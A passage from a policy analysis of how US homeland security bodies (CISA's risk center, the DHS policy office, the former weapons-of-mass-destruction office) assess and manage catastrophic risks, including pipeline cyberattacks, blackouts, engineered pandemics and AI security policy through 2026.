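CISA's *National Critical Functions* sets out four steps: identify, analyze, prioritize and manage. Officials choose worrying scenarios for each function and study the risks. They then rank the results in a risk register and bring agencies and companies together to act on them. They decide which plans come first based on both the size of the risk and how ready people are to act. This is practical, but it could lower the priority of a catastrophic risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

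Analysts start by breaking each function into parts. For "Supply water," they identify public water systems, then the treatment plants and other assets within them. Bob Kolasky, who then ran NRMC, reported in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (2021) that analysts had divided the 55 functions into 294 main sub-functions and 1,059 secondary ones, and had broken many of these down further, for a total of 3,319. The center was still checking these breakdowns with other agencies and companies.

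Analysts next look for dependencies within and between functions. They look for weaknesses such as a single point of failure, a scarce material, a shortage of skilled workers, or years of underinvestment. One weakness can matter in many disasters. For instance, if most of the country's gas compressor stations use pumps from the same manufacturer, a flaw in the pump and a fire at the factory are both national problems.

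The register's scenarios came from six areas: cyberattacks, supply chains, false or misleading information, natural hazards and climate change, pandemics, and terrorism. War between states and artificial intelligence did not have their own categories, though analysts could fit parts of both into the existing ones. CISA said in a fact sheet that the register should change as new risks emerge.

For each scenario, analysts judge likelihood from an adversary's intentions and abilities, or from how often the hazard has occurred. They estimate how much the scenario would disrupt the function, then the human, economic and psychological consequences and the effect on the government's ability to do its job. They can also set thresholds, such as Kolasky's examples of $500 million in lost business from electricity disruptions, or 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours.

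Those thresholds are only illustrations, but they suggest the scale NRMC had in mind. A bad storm could exceed either one. A register for catastrophic risk would need higher tiers to distinguish a months-long national blackout from a weekend outage.

Analysts can also start with an outcome the country could not tolerate and search for anything that might cause it. This works for unprecedented events, since they don't need a record of past engineered pandemics to ask what could leave hospitals without staff for a month. It doesn't produce a probability, however, so officials would still have to rely on judgment to compare that outcome with others.

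NRMC began building software called the Risk Architecture to combine the breakdowns with maps, models and simulations. It finished a first version in October 2021.

### A pipeline and a blackout

CISA had a chance to use the functions during a crisis in May 2021, when hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The attack disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. CISA published an assessment that month, and GAO reproduces parts of it.

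Transporting materials by pipeline was the first function affected. Markets in the Southeast depended on Colonial for fuel, and a second pipeline that ran beside part of it was already at or near capacity, so distributors would need trucks and barges instead. But qualified truck drivers were already scarce, so prices would rise and fuel trucks would become very hard to find.

The disruption then spread to a second function, storing fuel. On the Gulf Coast, storage sites could not send fuel out, so they would fill up and stop accepting more, and refineries would have to slow down or close. On the East Coast, storage sites would drain, leaving less fuel for any other emergency. Vehicles that move raw materials and finished goods would run short of fuel next, disrupting supply chains in the affected region and then companies across the country that relied on them.

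An asset list could have identified the pipeline as important, but it would not have shown that closing it could shut refineries hundreds of miles away that had not been hacked, or that truck drivers would become the bottleneck. This is good evidence that the method can produce useful analysis within days, but weaker evidence that the forecasts were right, because the pipeline reopened before most of the predicted effects of a long shutdown could occur.

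The government's most forceful response to the attack came from the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS. TSA had long had the authority to regulate pipeline operators but had preferred voluntary standards. After the attack, it ordered operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. NRMC, which could show officials how the damage would spread, had no authority to impose such requirements.

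An analyst could apply the same steps to the twelve-state blackout from FEMA's planning. The failure starts in electricity distribution. Water treatment plants switch to diesel generators, and their fuel has to come by pipeline or road from depots whose pumps also need electricity. When a treatment plant runs out of fuel, nearby hospitals may lose water and have to evacuate, even if their own generators still work.

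A blackout can also stop card payments, because stores need data networks to accept them, and the equipment that runs those networks depends on batteries and then on generators. Phone companies, water utilities, hospitals and the crews repairing the grid are soon all trying to buy the same diesel. The crews also need phones. If they can't get fuel or phone service, repairs take longer and every other shortage gets worse.

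The analyst might enter this in a register with a low likelihood, a high vulnerability because so many services need the same fuel, and severe consequences after a few days. The rating is less useful than knowing that diesel connects all these failures. Officials could decide in advance who would get diesel first and how to run depot pumps without the grid, and FEMA's planners could use these decisions directly.

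### What CISA has used the functions for

COVID-19 was the largest test of the National Critical Functions. On March 19, 2020, as governors closed workplaces, CISA issued guidance on which workers were essential to keeping infrastructure running, and later updated it four times. The agency also gave technical support to vaccine manufacturers. CISA officials told GAO that the functions had informed both efforts.

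The guidance was only advisory, but some states wrote it into their own rules, which gave it legal force there. Some businesses and administration officials treated it as authoritative elsewhere, and labor groups and local authorities sometimes objected. States and localities, rather than CISA, decided the disputed cases. The episode shows that DHS can influence decisions across the economy without the power to command anyone, at least when governors urgently need a list and no other is available.

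NRMC has also studied hazards that had not yet occurred. Federal News Network reported that NRMC had identified the functions most susceptible to an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. By the end of 2021 it was doing the same for climate-related hazards. It was also studying how new wireless networks would affect the functions, and the move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This work is closer to catastrophic-risk work than most of what FEMA measures.

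The National Critical Functions framework was never mainly about catastrophes. In a July 2020 update, CISA found that nearly 40 percent of the functions were local, so a disruption would not necessarily spread to a larger area.

### What GAO found in 2022

GAO interviewed 25 people and organizations involved in protecting infrastructure, including federal agencies, state officials, industry groups and CISA's own regional advisers. The strongest complaints about relevance concerned the old asset list. Seven of the 25 knew about CISA's new direction on the functions and supported it. Most of the others weren't involved, hadn't heard of the framework or didn't understand its goals.

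Even within CISA, five of six regional cybersecurity advisers were not using the National Critical Functions or did not know how they would affect the organizations they served. Advisers in one region pointed out that nobody had ranked the 55 functions, so all of them looked equally critical. Officials in one state found CISA's presentations on risk modeling too complicated to use. The confusion among CISA's own advisers matters, although the interviews covered only four sectors and six states and can't show how common these views were nationally.

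CISA replied that people with local duties were the least likely to know about the functions, which it had designed for national risks that cross sectors. NRMC had deliberately kept the later work at headquarters. The reply is partly fair, since the manager of a water plant doesn't need to know how analysts in Washington divided "supply water" into parts. But those analysts have to find out which chemicals the plant would run out of first, and a manager who doesn't understand the purpose of their questions has little reason to answer them.

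GAO also found that CISA had no available plan setting out what the framework should achieve and how. DHS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, two of which concerned the functions. It promised to involve more people by reaching out through a "community of interest" for each function, and to explain the framework's goals in a 2022 update of the National Infrastructure Protection Plan, last revised in 2013.

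That update seems never to have appeared. Federal News Network reported that CISA had told the DHS inspector general it would finish the update by September 2022. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the national plans as products of the Bush and Obama administrations. The delay affected other departments. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) found that the agencies responsible for individual sectors were looking to CISA for guidance on duties that Congress had given them in 2021, and that CISA was still working on that guidance.

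### The 2024 memorandum

On April 30, 2024, President Joe Biden replaced the 2013 infrastructure directive with the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-22. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), NSM-22 made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for carrying out the policy through CISA's director, whom it named National Coordinator.

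Under the memorandum, the agency responsible for each sector regularly assesses that sector's risks and writes a plan to manage them. CISA works with those agencies to write an assessment of the risks that cross sectors, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* explains. Every two years the Secretary must send the president a national plan summarizing what the government is doing about these risks, according to WaterISAC, a group through which water utilities share threat information.

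The memorandum requires departments to produce their own assessments on a schedule and DHS to combine them, which is much closer to coordination than anything in the 2022 Act. A president who wanted the same for global catastrophic risk could copy the design without waiting for Congress.

Biden also told CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities," the organizations whose failure could cause damaging failures across the nation. The list is not public. Unlike the old asset list, it names organizations instead of sites, so it could include a software company whose product runs in thousands of water plants even if none of the company's own buildings matters much. The government was to use the list to decide which organizations to help first and which should meet risk-management requirements. The memorandum left the agencies to decide how to choose the organizations.

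It is unclear how much of this still applies. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the national security adviser to review the memorandum and recommend changes within 180 days. The same order calls for revising the functions framework. In February 2026, five months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the adviser had made any recommendations. A presidential memorandum normally stays in force until a president replaces or cancels it, so the duties may well still formally apply. But an agency that expects new instructions has little reason to put much effort into the old ones.

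### How far the functions can help with catastrophic risk

The case for NRMC is strongest on cascading failure, because the functions framework starts from the connections between systems, which FEMA's and RAND's risk comparisons mostly leave out. In *Strengthening National Security*, written while she led NRMC, Harrington argues that its analysis across sectors is crucial to protecting infrastructure. Her argument is persuasive, because an electric utility has good reason to study its own transformers but much less reason to study how their failure would affect card payments.

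CISA's current leaders also want this kind of work. In a November 2 memo, acting director Nick Andersen listed understanding risky interdependencies between infrastructure systems among the agency's goals for fiscal year 2027, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*.

There is much less evidence that the analysis changes what companies do. The voluntary system has had successes, and in February 2025 the association of the states' chief election officials praised CISA for its security checks, briefings and help with incidents. But a 2013 study found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong groups of companies working on infrastructure protection. A 2011 study found that companies based decisions about reducing risk mainly on their own costs and benefits, and that many owners thought the government would or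 should pay for the wider harm if terrorists struck their facilities. These studies are old, but the incentive remains, because a utility that buys a spare transformer pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other people.

The Congressional Research Service notes that efforts to encourage voluntary investment have had uneven results, particularly for unlikely events with very large consequences. Most developed countries, including the United States, add legal requirements in some sectors. US examples include nuclear plants and now pipelines, but NRMC has no general power to make a company fix a weakness that its analysts find.

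Companies also share information mostly voluntarily, and they may hesitate to describe their weaknesses if competitors, regulators or the public might find out. Until 2025 they could discuss these weaknesses with officials in closed meetings of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. DHS abolished the council framework in March 2025 and took more than a year to replace it, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Partnerships could continue during the gap, but without the old protection for confidential discussions. The new system lets companies and agencies form four types of council, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026).

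Congress made one large exception in a 2022 law that requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. These reports would give analysts much better evidence on how failures spread. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and was still inviting comments on it in February 2026. The reports will cover only cyber incidents, so they will add little on pandemics or solar storms.

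The framework is also limited by its domestic focus. Kolasky defines the risks as risks to the nation, though he lists dependence on foreign suppliers as a weakness and accepts that some functions rely on communities abroad. This approach works for a shortage caused by trouble in one foreign country. In a nuclear winter, harvests would fail on several continents at once, and governments would compete for the same grain. NRMC could trace the effects on American food supplies, but someone else would have to work out which countries might still export and persuade them to do so.

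The functions also offer little help with the causes of many catastrophes. They are more useful against cyberattacks, where the attacker often needs the same weakness that NRMC finds, so fixing it can prevent the disaster. CISA can't prevent a volcanic eruption, but it can make the grid less fragile. In an engineered pandemic, NRMC could tell officials which workers, medicines and supplies the country would run out of first, but that wouldn't make a laboratory accident or an attack less likely.

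In a 2021 review for Congress, DHS discussed making the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses living organisms to make products, its own critical infrastructure sector. That could have brought more biotechnology companies into regular contact with the government before anything went wrong, though probably still on a voluntary basis. DHS did not formally recommend the change, and there are still 16 sectors.

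## The DHS policy office and headquarters risk analysis

Congress gave the DHS policy office the job of setting priorities for the whole department. Neither FEMA, which plans for the aftermath of disasters, nor CISA, which studies how infrastructure fails, has that role. Because the policy office runs no operations, a hurricane or a cyberattack is less likely to pull its staff away from long-term work. The office would be a natural place to study risks that involve several parts of DHS if the rest of the department had to act on its conclusions.

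### Duties without a budget

Congress wrote the policy office into law in December 2016. The U.S. Code's *Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans* puts a Senate-confirmed under secretary in charge, who also serves as the Secretary's principal policy adviser. The under secretary leads strategic planning, uses risk analysis to develop long-term goals, manages the department's leadership councils and handles its international work. That international role gives the office an advantage over FEMA and CISA, whose plans are mostly domestic.

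Component heads must coordinate with the office when they set or change policies, and must give it their statistical data. They don't have to take its advice, and the law gives it no say over their budgets.

The Secretary may assign the under secretary other responsibilities, so a Secretary could make the office responsible for catastrophic risk without waiting for Congress, and a later Secretary could reverse that just as easily. The office may have only one deputy under secretary unless Congress approves more in advance. In December 2022, Congress created an assistant secretary for trade and economic security in the office, through the same defense act that required DHS to assess global catastrophic risk.

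The office spends about $84 million to $86 million a year, according to the budget the White House (2026) sent to Congress in April. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommended $99.6 billion for the whole department, over a thousand times as much. That total excludes the $191 billion that a separate 2025 law gave seven components, most of it available through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

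The policy office contributes to the yearly budget mainly at the start, when it sends the components guidance on what to plan for and the chief financial officer tells them how much money to expect. The components respond with five-year spending plans, which senior leaders may change before the Secretary decides. The chief financial officer manages this process and defends the result.

### The review that DHS is supposed to conduct every four years

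The Quadrennial Homeland Security Review is the department's main regular look at long-term strategy. A 2007 law requires one every four years, starting in fiscal year 2009. The U.S. Code's *Quadrennial homeland security review* describes it as a comprehensive examination of the nation's strategy, so it should cover more than DHS. The Secretary must consult the heads of eight other departments and agencies, including the Secretary of Agriculture and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom is on the 2022 Act's list of partners. The 2007 law also authorizes money for the work, which the 2022 Act does not.

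On paper this would be a good way to keep catastrophic risk in front of senior officials. The review comes around every four years instead of every ten, and it has to put the department's missions in order of priority. But DHS has never delivered one on time, as GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) shows:

| Deadline | Report issued |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2009 | February 2010 |
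| December 31, 2013 | June 2014 |
| December 31, 2017 | None |
| December 31, 2021 | April 2023 |

Officials drafted a review in 2018 but never completed it, so DHS wrote its strategic plan for 2020 through 2024 without a finished review. The gap also made the next review harder to write, because it had to cover nine years of changing threats.

The 2023 Quadrennial Homeland Security Review did not fully meet 10 of the 21 legal requirements that GAO checked. It described six missions without ranking them and contained no real budget plan. Officials in the policy office could not tell auditors why, because the people who had done the work had left and had kept few records. The officials also could not produce the analysis behind DHS's decision to add the sixth mission, fighting crimes of exploitation.

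Consultation was also limited. DHS sent a draft to other departments, but its own list of those it had contacted omitted three of the eight it was required to consult. The auditors picked 11 outside organizations from another DHS list, and five of them did not remember taking part or knew little about the process.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2018) had already called for clearer roles at the policy office. DHS defined those roles in December 2019, but five years later it still had not written procedures for its main strategy work. The next review was due in fiscal year 2025.

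Congress has asked for better analysis but less detail about money. According to notes in the U.S. Code, in 2022 it required the review to base its priorities on a risk assessment and replaced the budget plan with a description of the resources required, "to the extent practicable." The Secretary must still tell two committees within 90 days how the findings affected acquisition plans and spending, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §347*.

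There is little evidence that the reviews have changed spending much. Since 2024, components have had to link changes in their spending plans to one of the review's missions, which budget staff added to a drop-down menu. An official can easily choose a mission for a program that would have existed anyway. The best example of influence comes from the immigration benefits agency, whose officials told GAO they had requested money for a new asylum role that the 2023 review highlighted. Even they relied more on the strategic plan and the Secretary's priorities.

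FEMA and CISA, the two DHS components that do most of the work on catastrophes, have made little use of the review that is supposed to guide them. FEMA used other guidance for its 2025 budget because the review came out too late, and CISA does not use the review at all, mainly because of its timing.

The review may also have been weaker than its name suggests. Reese (2014), in *2014 Quadrennial Homeland Security Review*, pointed out that the process and the report contribute to the strategy that White House staff write, but neither is itself a strategy.

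### A common language for risk

DHS had tried earlier to get its components to analyze risk the same way. In 2007 it set up an Office of Risk Management and Analysis in the directorate that later became CISA. In 2008 it published a risk lexicon, which it expanded in 2010. The lexicon defined risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, judged by its likelihood and consequences. A 2011 doctrine, *Risk Management Fundamentals*, described a common cycle that runs from defining a decision to checking its results.

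A shared vocabulary helps when agencies measure risk in different units, such as dollars or intruders, but it can't make a poor model reliable. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Academies study that had approved of DHS's work on natural disasters, found many of the department's other models weak and "not on a trajectory to improve." Some were so complicated that managers could not understand or test them. The committee also rejected the excuse that there is too little data to estimate terrorism risk. It recommended structured expert judgment, game theory and Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as evidence arrives.

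DHS closed the risk office soon after the doctrine came out. By 2014 a unit in the policy office was comparing risks across the department in a new product, the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization.

### How officials can rank unlike hazards

In 2016 the policy office asked RAND to improve that comparison. According to RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, DHS wanted the comparison to inform its five-year spending program, strategic guidance and research agenda. Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, and it is the most useful tool DHS headquarters has commissioned for comparing risks.

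Analysts begin with a long list of hazards and screen it with five questions. Does the danger come from outside the homeland security system? Is it an event or a lasting condition, rather than something that makes other hazards worse? Does it relate to DHS's priorities, especially those in the last quadrennial review? Does DHS have a leading or major supporting role in reducing it? Could it significantly harm people, the economy, the environment or government? A steering committee from across the department reviews the choices. In this case 28 hazards remained, from hurricanes and nuclear terrorism to counterfeit goods.

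The analysts then chose seven kinds of consequence to measure, including deaths, economic damage, lost public confidence and disruption of essential government functions. They also recorded how often each hazard occurs, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are. For deaths, injuries and economic damage, they gave both a yearly average and the worst single episode. The worst-episode figure avoids the averaging problem in FEMA's National Risk Index.

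The analysts then collect the data and write a short summary sheet for each hazard. Here are parts of three such sheets, with invented figures:

| | Hurricanes | Drug trafficking | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 100 | 50,000 | 100 |
| Most deaths in one episode | 3,000 | 20 | 500,000 |
| Average damage a year | $30 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Precision of the estimates | High | Medium | Low |

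Officials can use the sheets to rank the hazards by the deliberative method. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone. Everyone then decides how much weight to give each kind of harm, works out the order those weights imply, and compares it with the first ranking. The group discusses the differences, and members rank the hazards again.

Suppose one official ranks drug trafficking first because it kills the most people in an average year. Another ranks the biological attack first because 500,000 deaths at once would overwhelm every hospital. In discussion, the second official may concede that the estimate is very uncertain, and the first may accept that the same number of deaths does more damage in a month than over ten years. If they still disagree, they at least know that they disagree about which harms matter most and not about the facts, a distinction that a single score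 would have hidden.

Lundberg and Willis (2016), in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*, applied the deliberative method for ranking risks to homeland security with members of the public. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how DHS itself used a version of the method to reach a consensus on which cross-border threats stood out from a list that included terrorism, smuggling, diseases and invasive species.

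The method suits catastrophic risk well because people can rank a hazard without claiming to know its exact probability. The ranking depends heavily on which hazards are listed, though, and the 2018 list left out asteroids, artificial intelligence and war between states, largely because of the screening questions. A hazard had to be partly DHS's responsibility already, and it helped if the last quadrennial review had made it a priority, so it would be hard for a new threat to qualify. Lasting conditions such as drought could qualify, an improvement on the 2011 national assessment, but the analysts excluded climate change as a driver of other hazards. A national coordinator would have to drop the question about DHS's role, which would be easy.

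Getting DHS to keep using the method has proved harder. RAND designed it to be repeatable and transparent, partly in answer to GAO's criticism of the first two quadrennial reviews. DHS then abandoned the 2018 review. For the 2023 review, officials said they had read threat briefings and existing risk assessments, but they could not document how they had reached their conclusions.

### The office for weapons of mass destruction

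Until 2026, DHS had one unit built around a class of catastrophic threats, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Congress authorized it in December 2018 for five years, headed by an assistant secretary.

Some of this work addressed the causes of catastrophe, which DHS seldom does. Radiation monitors at ports can find smuggled nuclear material before anyone builds or sets off a bomb. Biological detection usually starts after a release. GAO reported in 2021 that BioWatch, the office's network of air samplers in major cities, could take 12 to 36 hours to detect a pathogen. Detection by then could still help doctors treat people sooner, but it would not stop the attack.

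The expiry date seriously damaged the office. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported in October 2023 that hundreds of employees faced losing their jobs while the administration lobbied Congress to save the office. The authorization lapsed that December, but Congress kept the office going by continuing to fund it. Federal News Network reported that the office lost 24 people, about a tenth of its staff, between October and February, and that its director told a House hearing the threat of closure had been a distraction.

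In early 2026, officials and lawmakers had three different plans for the office. A bill from Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, would have extended its authorization to February 2027 with no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7512 Introduced* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would have made it a distinct office within CISA, according to the consultancy CT Strategies. But the administration had earlier proposed breaking the office up, and Congress agreed to this in the 2026 spending law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains.

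The office no longer exists. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists where its roughly $375 million went:

| Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | $216.7 million | Biological support, training, nuclear detection in cities |
| Office of the Secretary | $57.2 million | Risk assessment, detection planning, biosurveillance center |
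| Science and Technology Directorate | $54.4 million | Research and development |
| Customs and Border Protection | $42.1 million | Radiation monitors |
| TSA, Coast Guard and Secret Service | $4.6 million | Portable detectors |

Congress told the Secretary to appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate the CWMD office's relocated functions, and to explain within 90 days how DHS would avoid any loss of capability. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) argues that replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator will greatly reduce the mission's influence. Coyle also thinks some of the moves make sense, since customs officers use the radiation monitors and FEMA already runs much of the department's training.

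Both points are reasonable. The separate tasks may continue or even be done better, but no official of the same rank now works full-time on the whole subject. That matters most for problems that no single office now covers in full, such as a biological attack that begins abroad, passes through an airport and ends in city hospitals.

Biological work is growing elsewhere in the department. The Science and Technology Directorate has made biosurveillance one of its top three priorities and plans "large investments" in it, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). It has tested detectors in the New York subway and is considering sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. Its chief scientist said he regularly thinks about biological agents escaping through careless science as well as malice. DHS is clearly still interested in the threat,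 but better detectors would do more to limit an outbreak than to prevent one.

### Whether headquarters can keep the long view

The breakup has made the policy office a stronger candidate in one respect, by giving it the job of assessing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks and planning how to detect them, with $33.2 million to do both. This is a large addition for an office of its size. A Secretary could create a small catastrophic-risk staff without a new law by combining the analysts who do this work with the quadrennial review, the ranking method and the office's foreign contacts.

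The policy office also has firmer legal protection than some other DHS offices. Its statute does not expire, whereas CISA's risk center has no statute of its own. Congress has also shown some interest in keeping headquarters as it is. When the administration proposed merging the Office of the Secretary, which funds the policy office, with the management and intelligence offices, the House Appropriations Committee told DHS to maintain the current structure.

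But legal protection for an office doesn't protect any particular subject it works on. Border and immigration work has much tighter deadlines than work on catastrophic risk. The under secretary is responsible by law for the department's immigration statistics. The Senate Appropriations Committee also gave the office 180 days to report on DHS's partnerships with local police, including those for immigration enforcement, and told it to help brief Congress within seven days of any executive action on the border. The annex required by the 2022 Act has no deadline, so staff responsible for both kinds of work will naturally do the border and immigration work first.

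Small units are also easy for new leaders to weaken. In March 2025, the head of DHS's terrorism-prevention hub, an Army veteran with more than two decades of national security experience, resigned as the administration began cutting the hub's staff. *The Intern in Charge* (Allam, 2025) reported that the replacement was a 22-year-old one year out of college. The hub lost its expertise even though Congress had not abolished it.

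DHS has missed its review deadlines under presidents of both parties, so the whole pattern can't be blamed on one administration. Better records would help, because new staff could repeat the last team's work instead of starting over, and so would a larger staff. But neither would give the office influence over what the components buy. For that, the Secretary would have to give the under secretary a real part in the budget decisions that the chief financial officer now manages. Congress would have to write that role into law for it to outlast the Secretary.

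## Technological, global and slow-building threats

DHS built most of its systems for disasters that strike inside the United States and have a clear start. An engineered pathogen, a dangerous AI system or a worldwide harvest failure could emerge abroad, go unnoticed for weeks or develop over years. DHS would have a role in each case, but other departments, foreign governments and private companies hold most of the means of stopping these threats.

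### An engineered pathogen

Suppose a small group overseas buys short pieces of synthetic DNA from several companies, assembles an altered virus and releases it in a foreign airport. Within two days, infected passengers have landed in New York and Los Angeles.

The best chance to stop the group comes when it orders the DNA. The company selling it can compare the order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published voluntary guidance on such screening in 2010. Inside the United States, the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, regulate laboratories that keep listed pathogens. A newly designed organism may not be on the list, and the rules don't apply to laboratories abroad. The United States would depend on its intelligence agencies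 to find the group and on the State Department to persuade another government to act. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectors.

DHS has an important influence on which drugs and vaccines the country stockpiles long before an attack. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Secretary of Homeland Security determines which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents pose a "material threat". HHS can use a special fund to buy drugs and vaccines, but only against those agents. HHS chooses the products, however, and it can't buy a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

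Once the virus is spreading, most of the decisions belong to HHS and the states:

| Stage | Expertise | Legal power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the group | Intelligence agencies, DNA companies | The foreign government; the FBI for suspects in the United States | Intelligence agencies, Justice |
| Detecting the first cases | Hospitals, state laboratories, CDC | States, HHS | States, HHS |
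| Slowing the spread | CDC, state health departments | States; CDC at the border and between states; the president for entry bans | States, HHS, DHS |
| Making vaccines and drugs | HHS, companies | HHS, through the Food and Drug Administration | HHS |
| Keeping people supplied | FEMA, HHS, states | The president, by declaring an emergency | FEMA's disaster fund, HHS |

DHS would help at several of these stages. Its air samplers might pick up the virus, though a doctor with a puzzling patient could well notice it first. Customs and Coast Guard officers would help enforce quarantines at ports and airports. But DHS would mostly carry out decisions that the CDC or the president had made.

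FEMA's role in a pandemic could grow quickly. HHS led the federal response to COVID-19 until March 2020, when the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating it, about two months after the first confirmed American case. President Trump then approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, which no president had done before. HHS had nothing comparable to FEMA's regional offices and disaster fund. FEMA therefore has good reason to prepare for a severe engineered pandemic, since it would probably end up coordinating the response even if it were unprepared.

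The case for putting DHS in charge of biological risk as a whole is weaker. Congress gave DHS the national stockpile of medicines in 2003, then returned it to HHS the next year. HHS can also change the country's defenses without DHS's agreement. In August 2025 it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly for a new virus, so the decision matters a great deal for defense against one. A catastrophic-risk office at DHS could have objected, but it could not have kept the projects going.

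DHS can screen arriving passengers, but it depends on diplomats and health officials for early news of an outbreak abroad. Because the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, US officials now rely more on direct arrangements with other governments for that news.

### What DHS did about AI in 2024

DHS had a larger role in AI policy in 2024 than it has now. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave the department several tasks, and most of the results appeared in spring 2024.

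In April 2024 DHS published voluntary guidelines that CISA had developed for the owners of critical infrastructure. They cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. A water utility, for example, could face a criminal who uses AI to write malicious software, or an intruder who corrupts the data its own AI relies on. The utility could also give an unreliable system control of its pumps. CISA advised owners to keep track of where they use AI, test it and decide who is responsible for it.

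The department's office for weapons of mass destruction wrote a report on how AI could affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DHS sent it to the president in April and published it in June. The office warned that AI could make such weapons easier to develop, and that existing gaps in biological and chemical security rules would become more dangerous as the tools spread. Few other federal offices were as well placed to study AI and these weapons together.

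DHS also set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, civil rights leaders and public officials. In November 2024 DHS published a framework developed with the board. The framework, also voluntary, divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government. Still, the board gave the Secretary a regular way to question the people building the most capable systems.

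Most of the organization behind this work is gone. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. That month acting Secretary Benjamin Huffman ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In March the department abolished the AI board itself, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The weapons office closed in 2026. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by the following May, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

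The advice in the 2024 guidelines remains sensible. Utilities still need to know where they use AI, for example. But AI systems that can break into computers on their own have become a much more immediate problem since then, and general management advice is only a modest defense against them.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs DHS to work with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber office to create a center where infrastructure companies can share warnings about AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the new center would be the first of its kind for a technology rather than a sector.

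### The June order and the White House task force

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, divides the government's work on AI and cybersecurity among several agencies. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives CISA a real but limited share:

| Task | Who leads | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
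| Defend civilian federal computer systems | DHS | Issues binding directives |
| Help rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools | DHS | Runs or expands the programs |
| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | Advises |
| Develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DHS | Acts for DHS |
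| Decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" | NSA | Advises |

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. If tests show that a model is dangerous, officials can try to persuade the company to delay its release, but they have no authority under the order to require a delay.

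Treasury is an odd choice to lead the clearinghouse. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a Treasury office that coordinates responses to cyber incidents in finance. CISA, by contrast, coordinates all 16 sectors. CISA's weakness may help explain the choice. In May, Axios reported that CISA was not among the agencies with early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and had little influence on the White House's response to it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters" when it examined who would run the new tests. But some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness well before the recent cuts, so restoring its budget might not be enough.

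In October the White House created a task force with much broader responsibilities, called the Super Intelligence Force after the president's preferred term for AI. President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, none from DHS: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and is supposed to coordinate the federal effort on AI, including contacts with infrastructure companies.

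Those contacts are a large part of CISA's job. The day after the announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out CISA's absence. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussions of the group, and that experts thought the task force could stumble in dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA staff may be helping in private, but a utility manager who wanted to know whom to call about AI would have good reason to be confused.

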